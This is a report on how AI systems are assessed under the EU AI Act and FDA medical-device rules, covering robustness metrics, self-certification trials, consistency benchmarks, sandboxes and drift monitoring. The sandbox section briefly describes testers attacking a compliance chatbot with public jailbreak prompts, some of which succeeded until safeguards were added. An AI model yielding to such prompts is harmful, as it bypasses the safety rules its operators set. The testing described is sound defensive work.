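If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider described in its original documentation do not count as substantial modifications under the Act. The loan model's provider, for example, could describe monthly retraining, the tests that follow each round and the error rates at which it would reject the new version. The Act's definition of a substantial modification refers to unplanned changes in general, which suggests that ordinary planned updates may also be exempt, but the explicit exemption covers only systems that continue to learn.

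Whether the plan protects borrowers can depend on how it words its limits. Suppose it allows each new version to refuse up to half a percentage point more good borrowers than the one before. A model that starts by refusing 8% of them could reach 11% after six monthly updates without breaking the plan. A fixed ceiling of 10% would prevent this. The Act requires the provider to describe how the system will stay compliant, but it doesn't specify which kind of limit to use.

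If the bank, as deployer, substantially modified the model by retraining it, the bank would become the provider and would need to carry out its own assessment. Under the 2026 regulation, the original firm must then supply enough documentation, warn of known faults and give the bank technical access for testing. The firm can avoid these duties by specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, but this would make little sense for a loan model that is already high-risk.

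### Monitoring and incident reports

Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their use, and check whether the systems still comply. The Commission was going to require a standard template for the monitoring plan. The 2026 regulation replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027. The change is meant to let each provider adapt its plan to its own organisation, but it will make the plans harder to compare.

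Ordinary records do not show some failures. A bank learns whether applicants will repay only by lending to them, so it can count the loan model's bad loans but not its wrongful refusals. The 10% pass mark limits wrongful refusals.

The bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of the applicants the model rejects. Suppose the model rejects 50,000 of 200,000 applicants in a year, and the bank lends to 500 of those rejected anyway. If 200 of them repay, about 20,000 of all the rejected applicants would probably have repaid. If 140,000 of the approved applicants also repay, the model wrongly rejects about 12.5% of good borrowers (20,000 out of 160,000), with a margin of error of just over one percentage point. This rate is above the limit. The bank would have to accept about 300 bad loans to learn this, and Article 72 doesn't require it to run such a test.

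Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must generally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten days if someone died and two days if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted. Unlawful discrimination by the loan model could qualify, but a refused applicant sees only one decision, and detecting the pattern requires comparing many. The duty to report therefore works best when the provider is already looking for discrimination.

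### How much self-assessment proves

The case against self-assessment is strong while the standards are unfinished. The loan model's provider chooses the metric, the limit and the test files, then decides whether its results are "appropriate", and it profits if it decides they are. It could apply the CE mark after a week of testing or a year, and the bank could not tell which from the mark.

Supporters of self-assessment can point to long experience with ordinary products. EU law lets manufacturers of many goods declare their own conformity and holds them responsible if the declaration is false. The Act's preamble also notes that existing certifiers' experience is in product safety, and gives this as part of the reason for limiting third-party assessment of AI systems outside that field, at least at first. Sending every hiring and lending model to a notified body could also cause long delays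 because there are so few assessors. For a small firm, the cost might keep a useful product off the market.

Self-assessment also creates evidence, because a provider must record its metrics, thresholds and results before sale. An authority can later rerun the tests and compare the results. Breaches of the provider's duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. These fines give firms a reason to keep honest records if they think an authority may check them.

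The comparison with ordinary products is weaker than it sounds, though. According to the NIST primer in the first section, regulators generally accept a supplier's declaration when a fault would do little damage or when they can punish the supplier. High-risk AI can do a lot of damage by definition, so the case for accepting a declaration depends on punishment, and authorities can punish only the failures they discover. The owner of a faulty kettle notices when it gives them a shock, but a person wrongly refused a loan may assume the bank had a good reason. Kettle makers also have detailed standards for measuring faults.

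Third-party assessment would not fully solve this problem. A notified body would be independent and could run its own tests, but it would still have to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means without a finished standard. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to lending, hiring and the other listed uses without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Authorities could provide evidence on how well self-assessment prevents harm by rerunning the tests for a random sample of self-assessed systems and publishing how many providers' declarations were correct.

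## From the EU's legal wording to a test of robustness

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before a laboratory can test a system against that wording, somebody has to decide which disturbances the system must withstand, how severe they may be, how likely they are, which metric to use and what the pass mark is. Until harmonised standards cover these subjects, each provider makes these decisions itself.

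### What the wording settles

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret Article 15's other phrase, "as resilient as possible", to mean that the "appropriate" level of robustness is the highest possible. This is less demanding than it sounds, because other articles require providers to take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and allow some risk to remain.

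Robustness in the Act covers accidents, such as a dirty camera lens. Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity, where a system need only be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues suggest that lawmakers chose a slightly lower bar for attacks because providers have less control over them. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for both accidents and attacks, so a single robustness score in a paper can mix evidence for two legal requirements.

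The Act also applies to whole systems, while most research tests models. A face recognition model that fails on blurred pictures could still be part of a robust system if another program rejects blurred pictures first.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) splits the remaining decisions into "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that has to stay stable, and "robustness to what", the disturbances. It compares two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer model with six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from China and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams measured how well the model separated sick from healthy patients before and after the disturbance. But a model could resist those attacks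 and still fail on badly focused images, or work in both countries and still be easy to attack.

The choice of metric can change which model counts as more robust. Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between undisturbed and disturbed inputs. Suppose one model is right on 90% of sharp pictures and 78% of blurred ones, and another is right on 70% and 68%. The second counts as more robust because it loses only two points, although the first is more accurate on both kinds of picture. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can also look more robust under one measure of accuracy than another, which lets a provider choose the measure that makes its model look best.

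### An emotion recognition system assessed by its developers

In a trial published in January 2026, researchers made these decisions for RIOT, an art installation that shows a film and changes its plot in response to the viewer's emotion, which software classifies from webcam video of their face. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, and classes most other uses as high-risk.

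*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes how three researchers in Austria assessed the software with the AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The team covered only reliability and fairness. It lacked time for others that also carried medium risk, so the trial did not assess resistance to attack.

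The team had assessed the original software in earlier work and found faults it couldn't fix, because nobody maintained the program any longer. The team therefore rebuilt the model from the published descriptions. This first version sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The team needed further tests to find a problem that the accuracy figure did not show. The model's confidence in its answers was about 27%. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads its confidence over the options, was 1.38, close to the maximum for four options of ln 4 ≈ 1.386. The model was therefore rating all four emotions as almost equally likely.

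The researchers then replaced the network of about 1,700 adjustable numbers with one of more than 300,000. They added a third collection of photographs, bringing the total to 23,630, and expanded this to about 260,000 with altered copies. They blurred, darkened or rotated some copies and drew shapes on others to imitate headscarves, caps or strands of hair. The original photographs had no labels for sex, race or age, so the team used software to estimate these. Errors in the estimates would carry over into the fairness results.

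The new model was right on 68.2% of test pictures, above the team's minimum of 60%.

| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 68.2% |
| Women | 69.8% |
| Men | 66.2% |
| White people | Nearly 70% |
| Asian people | 67% |
| Black people | 62% |
| People aged 70 or over | 45.6% |
| Blurred pictures | 54.9% |
| Each other type of alteration | Over 66% |

The team concluded that the model met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, even though two results in the table are below 60%. It accepted the result for older people because they were not the installation's main audience and it could find no more photographs of them, and the result for blur because whoever runs the installation can control the picture quality. Both reasons are sensible for an art installation, but the first would be indefensible in a hospital. The team says that other uses would require a fix before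 certification.

The model would have failed if the minimum had been 70%, or if the 60% minimum had applied to each age group separately. The verdict also depends on how likely each disturbance is. If the model is right on 68.2% of sharp pictures and 54.9% of blurred ones, its overall accuracy stays above 60% until about 62% of the pictures are blurred ((68.2 − 60)/(68.2 − 54.9) ≈ 0.62).

The improvement is probably real, but the trial established less than the figures suggest. The team tested the two versions on different sets of pictures, so the rise from 53.9% to 68.2% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The new model had also trained on the types of alteration used in the robustness test, so its results show how it handles familiar ones. The scores of Chinese chatbots that train on their own question banks have a similar limitation.

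The rise in confidence from 27% to 78.7% is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model went from very underconfident to somewhat overconfident. A well-calibrated model is right about as often as its confidence suggests. The first version was right about twice as often as its confidence implied, and the second was right about ten percentage points less often than its confidence implied. The assessment counted this change as meeting the target.

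The researchers give two reasons why their work was not a legal conformity assessment. First, the harmonised standards were not ready, so no result could create a presumption of conformity. Second, the Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it does not fulfil the procedure the Act requires, which ends in an EU declaration of conformity. The missing standards matter more for an emotion recognition system than for a loan model, because emotion recognition counts as biometrics, and without suitable standards or common specifications the system's provider would need a notified body.

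### How many of the checks are tests

The team found the low confidence scores by running the model. Most of the checks in the mapping described in the first section, which Buscemi and colleagues proposed in December 2025, don't involve running anything. The mapping divides the Act's demands into 11 requirements and 48 smaller ones, and matches them with 66 methods of verification. Of these, 13 are tests and 53 are what Buscemi and colleagues call controls, meaning checks on documents, procedures and safeguards.

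Technical testing is concentrated in Article 15. Five of the seven methods for robustness and accuracy are tests: the stress testing, fault injection and red teaming described earlier, detection of drift, and a check that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. This last check would have detected the emotion model's overconfidence. The other two methods, back-up components and a way to hand over to a human, are controls. The other eight tests include checks for gaps in the data, comparisons between protected groups, and continuous monitoring after sale. All the methods for human oversight, accountability, quality management and record-keeping are controls.

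An assessor could check stress testing, like red teaming, just by reading the provider's report, because the question is only whether the system "has been exposed to extreme loads or edge cases". None of the five tests for Article 15 has a pass mark.

Buscemi and colleagues tried the mapping on a system, built with the Swedish truck maker Scania, that detects cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks. Engineers tested early models under heavy simulated traffic and attacked the system with manipulated messages. Other entries in the mapping are still instructions, such as to monitor the network for drift and to fall back on simpler rules if confidence drops. The mapping can organise work on a real product, but without published error rates, readers can't tell how well the product withstood the tests.

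### Disturbed inputs, attacks and proofs

Engineers have three main ways to produce technical evidence of robustness. In a perturbation test, they alter inputs, for instance by blurring photographs, and compare accuracy with and without the change. Anyone can repeat the test, and the result is easy to understand, but it covers only the disturbances and severities that the tester chose. The emotion model's figure of 54.9% applies to one way of blurring pictures, and heavier blur would presumably lower it.

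In an attack test, a person or a program searches for a change that makes the system fail. The tester has to limit the size of the change, because swapping one face for another would prove nothing. If an attack succeeds on 35 pictures, at least those 35 are vulnerable, but a better attack might succeed on more, so the test gives a lower bound on the system's weakness. Tamponi and colleagues note that weaker attacks can make a model seem more robust than it is if it was trained on poor data to resist attacks. Nolte and colleagues add that attackers keep adapting to new defences, so no test result guarantees protection for long.

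Certified robustness replaces the search with a mathematical proof. The proof gives a distance, called the input's certified radius, within which no change to the input can alter the system's answer.

Suppose a simple loan model gives an applicant three points for each €1,000 of monthly income and four points for each year in their current job, and approves anyone with more than 20 points. An applicant with €6,000 a month and three years in the job gets 30 points, ten above the limit. If €1,000 and one year each count as one unit of change, the shortest distance to a refusal is 10/√(3² + 4²) = 2. The certified radius is 2, and no combination of changes shorter than that can turn the approval into a refusal. The worst change of length 2 removes €1,200 of monthly income and 1.6 years in the job, which leaves exactly 20 points, so the model refuses the loan.

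A change larger than the radius doesn't always alter the answer. If the applicant's income fell by €3,000 and nothing else changed, the score would be 21 and the model would still approve the loan. The radius is exact for this model, but an exact calculation is usually impractical for a large neural network, so software proves that the answer stays the same within a radius smaller than the true one.

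Combining an attack with a proof gives an upper and a lower bound on a model's robustness. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 face images correctly when they are unaltered. An attack that changes each pixel's brightness by no more than 1% makes it fail on 35 of those 90, so it can be robust to changes of that size on at most 55. A proof shows that it is robust to them on at least 40. The other 15 are undetermined. The model therefore certainly fails if the pass mark is 60% and certainly passes if it is 40%. If the pass mark is 50%, neither method can determine the result, and the regulator would have to specify in advance whether a model in this position passes or fails.

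Certificates are strong evidence about a narrow question. Tamponi and colleagues note that formal proofs rest on restrictive assumptions, and the most important here is how a small change is defined. Blur or a scarf would usually alter a picture far more than a 1% limit on each pixel allows. The proof also shows only that an answer is stable. If the model mistakes fear for calm, a certificate shows that it will make the same mistake on every slightly altered copy.

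### Right on average and right every time

Article 15 also requires systems to "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle, without defining the phrase. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in accuracy or robustness over time could count as consistent performance, but somebody would still have to decide how low. A system can also be inconsistent within a single day if it answers the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

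*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, measured this second kind of inconsistency. Its benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

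The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The team then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure. With a pass mark of 90%, all five would pass on single tries, but only OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with 92.4%, would pass on the stricter measure.

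The size of the fall depends on whether a model's errors are random. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If each try were independent, it would get 16 in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). If it always got some questions right and always got others wrong, and the ones it failed were scattered at random, it would complete about 91% of the groups (0.978⁴). Its actual score is close to 91%, so most of its errors come from questions that it reliably fails. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model failed on every try and half to questions that it sometimes got right.

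A laboratory therefore needs to vary questions as well as repeat them. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a group of four variants, it usually failed on exactly one and answered the other three correctly every time. A test with only one version of each question could easily miss such a failure. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

The team deliberately chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the 86% does not estimate how models perform in ordinary use. It also has no human equivalent, because the team did not ask people to answer 16 times. People who answered one question from each group were right 91% of the time, below the best models' score on a single try. All the runs took place over a short period, so they do not test whether a model would stay accurate after an update, which is part of what Article 15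 requires.

### General standards or standards for each use

Tamponi and colleagues argue that no general standard can settle these choices, because robustness depends on the system's use, its data and the type of model. A self-driving car may need protection against attacks that hardly matter for a system that forecasts the spread of a virus. They fear that standards written for all AI systems would be so general that a provider could satisfy them superficially.

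They propose general standards that set out shared terms and principles, and more detailed standards for each field that list the likely disturbances and suitable tests. Because standards quickly become outdated, the European standards bodies would also keep a public collection of recommended methods, to which providers could propose additions.

The European Commission's research centre, by contrast, has recommended a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. Fewer standards are quicker to write and easier to keep consistent. But the centre also wants these standards to be clear and prescriptive enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. The Commission's position in its formal request to the standards bodies is closer to theirs, since it asked for at least a range of technical options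 that providers can match to a system's purpose.

The emotion recognition trial supports taking context into account, because an accuracy of 45.6% for people over 70 is tolerable in some settings and unacceptable in others. But the layered plan would require committees that are already late to write many more documents. Providers would also have a reason to recommend tests that their own products pass, so someone would have to vet the collection.

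The standards bodies are adding detail, apparently property by property rather than industry by industry. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, records that work on two separate European standards, one for robustness and one for accuracy, began on 4 August 2026.

### What a regulatory sandbox adds

Providers can also work out an appropriate test with a regulator in a regulatory sandbox, where they try out a system under official supervision for a limited time before selling it. Every EU member state must have at least one sandbox by August 2027. Taking part is voluntary, and providers who follow the agreed plan in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act, though other laws still apply.

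At the end of the sandbox, the authority issues an exit report on what the provider did and learned. Ahern (2025) writes in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that the report creates no presumption of conformity, but notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take it "positively into account". Some researchers want it to carry more legal weight, so that firms don't have to prove the same things twice. The objection is that firms could use a brief supervised trial to make a product look safer than it is. Ahern also warns that national sandboxes may interpret the Act differently, which would let providers choose the easiest one.

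Sandbox results will be hard to compare if every team uses its own tools and formats. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes free software intended to solve this problem. Users describe their system, choose tests from a catalogue and store the results in a common format. The software then produces separate reports for engineers, lawyers and regulators. In October 2026 the catalogue had ten sets of tests for language models and older kinds of machine learning.

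The developers tested part of the Configurator in a pilot sandbox run by EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that stood in for a national authority. An Italian start-up had built a chatbot that helps organisations write data protection assessments. Testers attacked it with a public set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, and a notable share of the attacks worked. The start-up added safeguards, and the chatbot resisted the attacks better in a second run. EUSAIR attached the results to its exit report.

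The pilot led to an improvement in the product before it went on sale, which is the main argument for sandboxes. But the second run used the same benchmark as the first, so it can't rule out that the safeguards mainly stop attacks like those in the benchmark. The testers also ran their tests outside the Configurator and imported the results, so the pilot tried out the common format and the reports, but not the software that runs tests or the tamper-evident log.

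The Configurator leaves people to decide which disturbances matter and what score is good enough. In a self-assessment, a provider that helps to choose the tests can make its system look good by leaving out tests the system would fail, without misreporting anything. The Configurator is designed to list the chosen tests in the final report, so that an authority can see what was not tested. The developers leave open who should have the final say over the tests, but their design lets an authority require a minimum set. If the authority fixed that set, the size of the disturbances and the pass marks before seeing any results, the provider would have much less room to choose favourable tests.

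## Medical devices in the United States: approving changes in advance

Before first selling AI medical software in the United States, a company can agree with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on how it will later change the product and which tests each new version must pass. The document that sets this out is called a predetermined change control plan. If a new version passes the tests in the plan, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. The EU's AI Act also exempts some planned changes from a new assessment, but the FDA has described in much more detail what a plan should contain.

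### Three routes to market

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, and 76% of them were in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The total was 1,451 a year earlier. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* notes that none of the devices uses generative AI.

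| Route | Type of device | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already legally on sale | The device is substantially equivalent to the older one |
| De Novo classification | New in kind, with low or moderate risk | FDA's controls give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | Highest risk | Its own evidence gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |

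Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer picks an older device with the same intended use, called the predicate. The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate if it works in the same way. If it works differently, it still qualifies as long as the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

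The FDA therefore compares a device with another product rather than with a required error rate. It might accept a program that finds 88% of lung nodules as equivalent to one that finds 90%, and later accept a third that finds 86% as equivalent to the one that finds 88%. Its reviewers can refuse at any step, but there is no published minimum detection rate to prevent this gradual decline.

The manufacturer of software that reads images usually tests it on stored images that experts have already labelled, and gives FDA the results. FDA expects the test images to be independent of the training images, and generally to come from different hospitals. Some manufacturers also compare how well doctors read the images with and without the software. In both cases the manufacturer runs the test and FDA reviews the results, whereas China's internet regulator questions chatbots itself.

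### What the plan contains

A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model often could. Congress created an exception in December 2022. Under section 360e-4 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, FDA may approve a plan for future changes along with a device, and changes consistent with the plan then need no new submission. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes.

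FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which FDA kept when it reissued the document in August 2025. The document makes recommendations, but a manufacturer must follow its own plan once FDA has authorised it. Selling a version of the device that departs from the plan is generally illegal, and FDA can seize the devices or ask a court to stop the sales.

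The description of modifications lists the planned changes. FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer states how often it will update the device, whether software or people will make the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, but suggests limiting how much those devices can change.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, retrain the model, test each change, and tell users about the update. It also sets the pass marks for the tests. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original prevents the gradual decline that a plan for the loan model could allow.

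The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, of the changes in combination, and of their effects on the rest of the device. It covers combinations because a change that is harmless alone may cause harm when made after others.

### A feeding-tube reader and a new X-ray machine

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that checks chest X-rays of patients with feeding tubes. If a tube seems to be in the wrong place, the program moves that X-ray up the radiologist's queue. Suppose it catches 90% of misplaced tubes in images from the two makes of X-ray machine it was designed for, and the manufacturer wants to add a third make.

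In the description of modifications, the manufacturer might state that it will retrain the model on images from the third make, at most once a year, and send the same version to every hospital. For the protocol, it might collect 250 X-rays of misplaced tubes taken on the third make, at hospitals that supplied no training images, and have three radiologists confirm each one. The new version would pass if it caught at least 223 of the 250 (89.2%), produced no more false alarms than the original, and did no worse than the original on the two older makes. The impact assessment would cover risks such as extra false alarms, which push other patients' urgent X-rays down the queue.

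A version that actually catches 85% of misplaced tubes on the new machine has less than a 4% chance of passing. The chance is about 71% for a version that catches 90% and about 99% for one that catches 93%.

The protocol's wording matters as much as the number. Suppose it required images of 250 misplaced tubes without specifying the make of machine, and only 50 came from the new make. The program could catch 188 of the 200 from older machines and 35 of the 50 from the new make. It would pass with a total of 223, despite missing 30% of misplaced tubes on the machine the update was for.

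If a version fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that change. FDA allows another test if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable when, for example, a clerk has mislabelled a batch of images. But a manufacturer that looks for labelling errors only after a failure gives itself extra chances to pass.

### Changes that still need a new submission

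A change needs FDA's usual scrutiny if it is not in the plan, or if the manufacturer could not follow the protocol. FDA uses hypothetical devices to illustrate which changes need this scrutiny.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding-tube reader | Catching more misplaced tubes, or working with more makes of X-ray machine | Also detecting collapsed lungs |
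| Skin lesion analyser | Running on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | Using a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Intensive care monitor | Giving fewer false alarms with almost the same sensitivity | Predicting that a patient will become unstable, instead of detecting it |
| Ventilator adviser | Better settings for one group of patients | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

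In the feeding-tube example, the collapsed-lung feature is as accurate as the original function but still needs a submission, because FDA has never considered what happens when that feature is wrong. In the stricter ventilator example, the change was in the plan but still needs a submission, because the manufacturer changed the definition of a correct answer.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) points out that changing the plan also usually requires a new submission. If FDA and the manufacturer can't agree on a plan, FDA may authorise the device without one.

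Congress also limited the use of updated devices as predicates. A competitor must compare its product with the version that FDA originally reviewed, not one updated under a plan, unless FDA has cleared the updated version in a later submission. Without this rule, a company could bring a device to market by comparing it with software whose test results FDA had never seen. The rule also means a competitor may have to match only the older and possibly worse version.

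### Two kinds of drift

A plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes. A device can also get worse while its software stays the same.

Suppose a device receives an input *x*, such as an X-ray, for which the correct answer is *y*, such as whether a tube is misplaced. In input drift, the mix of inputs, P(*x*), changes but the correct answer for any given input does not. This might happen, for example, when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating older patients. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and correct answers, P(*y*|*x*), changes. For example, when COVID-19 arrived, a hazy pattern on a lung scan that had usually meant one disease often meant another.

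A hospital can detect input drift without knowing the correct answers, by comparing this month's images with last year's. But the comparison doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen, since a new scanner may produce clearer images that the software reads better. Concept drift can leave the images looking the same as before, so to detect it the hospital has to find out what was actually wrong with the patients.

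That takes a lot of patients. Suppose a device's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, was 90% at approval, and a hospital wants to know whether it has fallen to 85%. The hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of confirmed positive cases it needs is

n = (1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 252.

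If 2% of patients have the disease, the hospital needs about 12,600 patients whose true condition it knows. At 1,000 patients a month, that takes more than a year. Detecting a fall to 88% would take nearly six times as many patients, and detecting a fall to 80% about 3,450. Hospitals could get an answer sooner by pooling their data, but the average might hide a failure at one hospital.

The decline is also hard to notice in daily work. Among the 12,600 patients, the device would flag 214 of the 252 sick ones instead of 227. If it wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, the total number of alerts falls by less than 1%. The 13 extra missed cases are among more than 11,000 patients whom the device didn't flag, and doctors have little reason to examine those patients again. If the hospital fully examined 1,000 of them at random, it would expect to find about two missed cases before the decline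 and three after.

### When treatment changes the answer

Devices that predict illness have a further problem because doctors act on the predictions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The device flags 90 of these, along with 90 other patients, and prompt treatment prevents half of the 90 deteriorations. The hospital's records then show 55 patients who deteriorated, of whom the device had flagged 45. Its recorded sensitivity is 82%, although it identified 90% of the patients who would have deteriorated without treatment.

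If better care from doctors prevented 80% of those deteriorations, the recorded sensitivity would fall to 64%, which would look like drift. Retraining on these records would make matters worse, because the model would learn to classify patients like those the doctors had saved as not at risk.

The device can also appear more accurate than it is. If doctors order more tests for flagged patients, they will find more disease in them, while disease in unflagged patients stays undiscovered and is never counted as a miss. The hospital could avoid both errors by running the device for some patients without showing doctors the alerts. Withholding alerts is easy to defend while no one knows whether the device works, but becomes much harder to defend once they do.

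### The Epic sepsis model

A 2021 study showed how far a model's performance in a hospital can fall short of its developer's figures. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, had built a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. FDA had not cleared the model as a device, so the episode is not evidence that FDA's review failed.

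*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model gave alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

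The team also found that the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The team couldn't establish whether the model had drifted or had never worked as well as Epic reported, partly because Epic had defined sepsis differently. Either way, hospitals were relying on figures from other patients, and it took tens of thousands of records to find out that those figures did not hold in Michigan.

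### Recalls, trials and adverse events

FDA-authorised devices have a public record of recalls and reported harms, though it is a thin one.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024 with FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. The recalls were most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had not been tested in clinical trials.

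These results fit the idea that weak testing before sale lets faults through, but they don't prove it. Few AI devices have had a clinical trial, so most recalled devices would lack one even if trials made no difference. Many of the devices had been on sale for only a short time, which makes early recalls a larger share of the total. The list also includes entire scanners with an AI feature, which a company might recall for a fault unrelated to the model.

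*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined FDA's public summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Almost half of the summaries did not describe the study design, more than half gave no sample size, and about 95% left out the patients' demographics. Six devices had data from a randomised trial. FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but a hospital choosing a device has only the summary and whatever the manufacturer will share.

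The same team found 489 adverse event reports, which included 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The reports concerned only 36 of the 691 devices. The other 655 may also have harmed patients, because a missed diagnosis is harder to notice and report than a fault such as an overheating scanner. If software misses a tumour, the patient may be diagnosed a year late without anyone connecting the delay with the software. FDA's guidance asks manufacturers how they will track misdiagnoses that don't meet the criteria for an adverse event.

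Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, after studying the reports on about 950 devices. They argue that FDA's database captures problems such as drift poorly because it records single events. If a device's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, it misses more cases, but each extra miss looks just like an ordinary one.

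### FDA's open questions

In September 2025, the FDA asked for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use, including methods for managing performance drift, "such as detecting changes in input and output" (quoted in Newberger 2025, *Request for Comments*). A hospital can monitor these changes cheaply, but they don't include the patient's true condition, which is expensive to determine. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025, and the request imposed no new duties.

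FDA's main guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including monitoring after sale, is still a draft from January 2025. It was on FDA's second-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Since February 2026, FDA's binding requirements for manufacturers' quality systems have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for medical devices. Companies have to make every planned change within such a system.

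Generative AI may strain the change plans further. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the paper classifies risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Another firm, Covington (2026), notes that FDA also asks about managing changes and about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that device makers buy from other companies. A plan assumes that the manufacturer controls what changes. If a supplier alters the foundation model, the device may behave differently even if the manufacturer changed nothing.

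The paper is neither a policy nor a draft policy. It drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society for regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two measures of risk but warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027.

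### Is it wise to approve changes in advance?

Without a plan, a manufacturer that wants to retrain its model has to prepare a submission and wait, so many would leave the model alone. When FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the market as "locked", meaning they could not adapt over time. A locked model avoids the risk of a bad update, but it still becomes outdated as scanners, patients and treatments change. Software updates for cars involve the same trade-off.

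The manufacturer must also set its pass marks in the plan, before it sees the results. Self-assessing providers under the AI Act must also set theirs in advance, but nobody outside the company has to agree to them. FDA reads the plan first and can insist on a higher mark or a better sample.

The main objection is that FDA approves the method and may never see the results. The manufacturer collects the data, runs the test, decides whether the new version passed and files the record. If it later submits the device for another change, it must summarise the updates it has made, but FDA doesn't intend to review again whether they were adequate. In effect, the manufacturer assesses its own updates against criteria that FDA has approved. An inspector can ask for the records, and a company that faked them would risk serious penalties. But an honest company could use an unrepresentative test set without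 realising it, and the mistake could go unnoticed for years.

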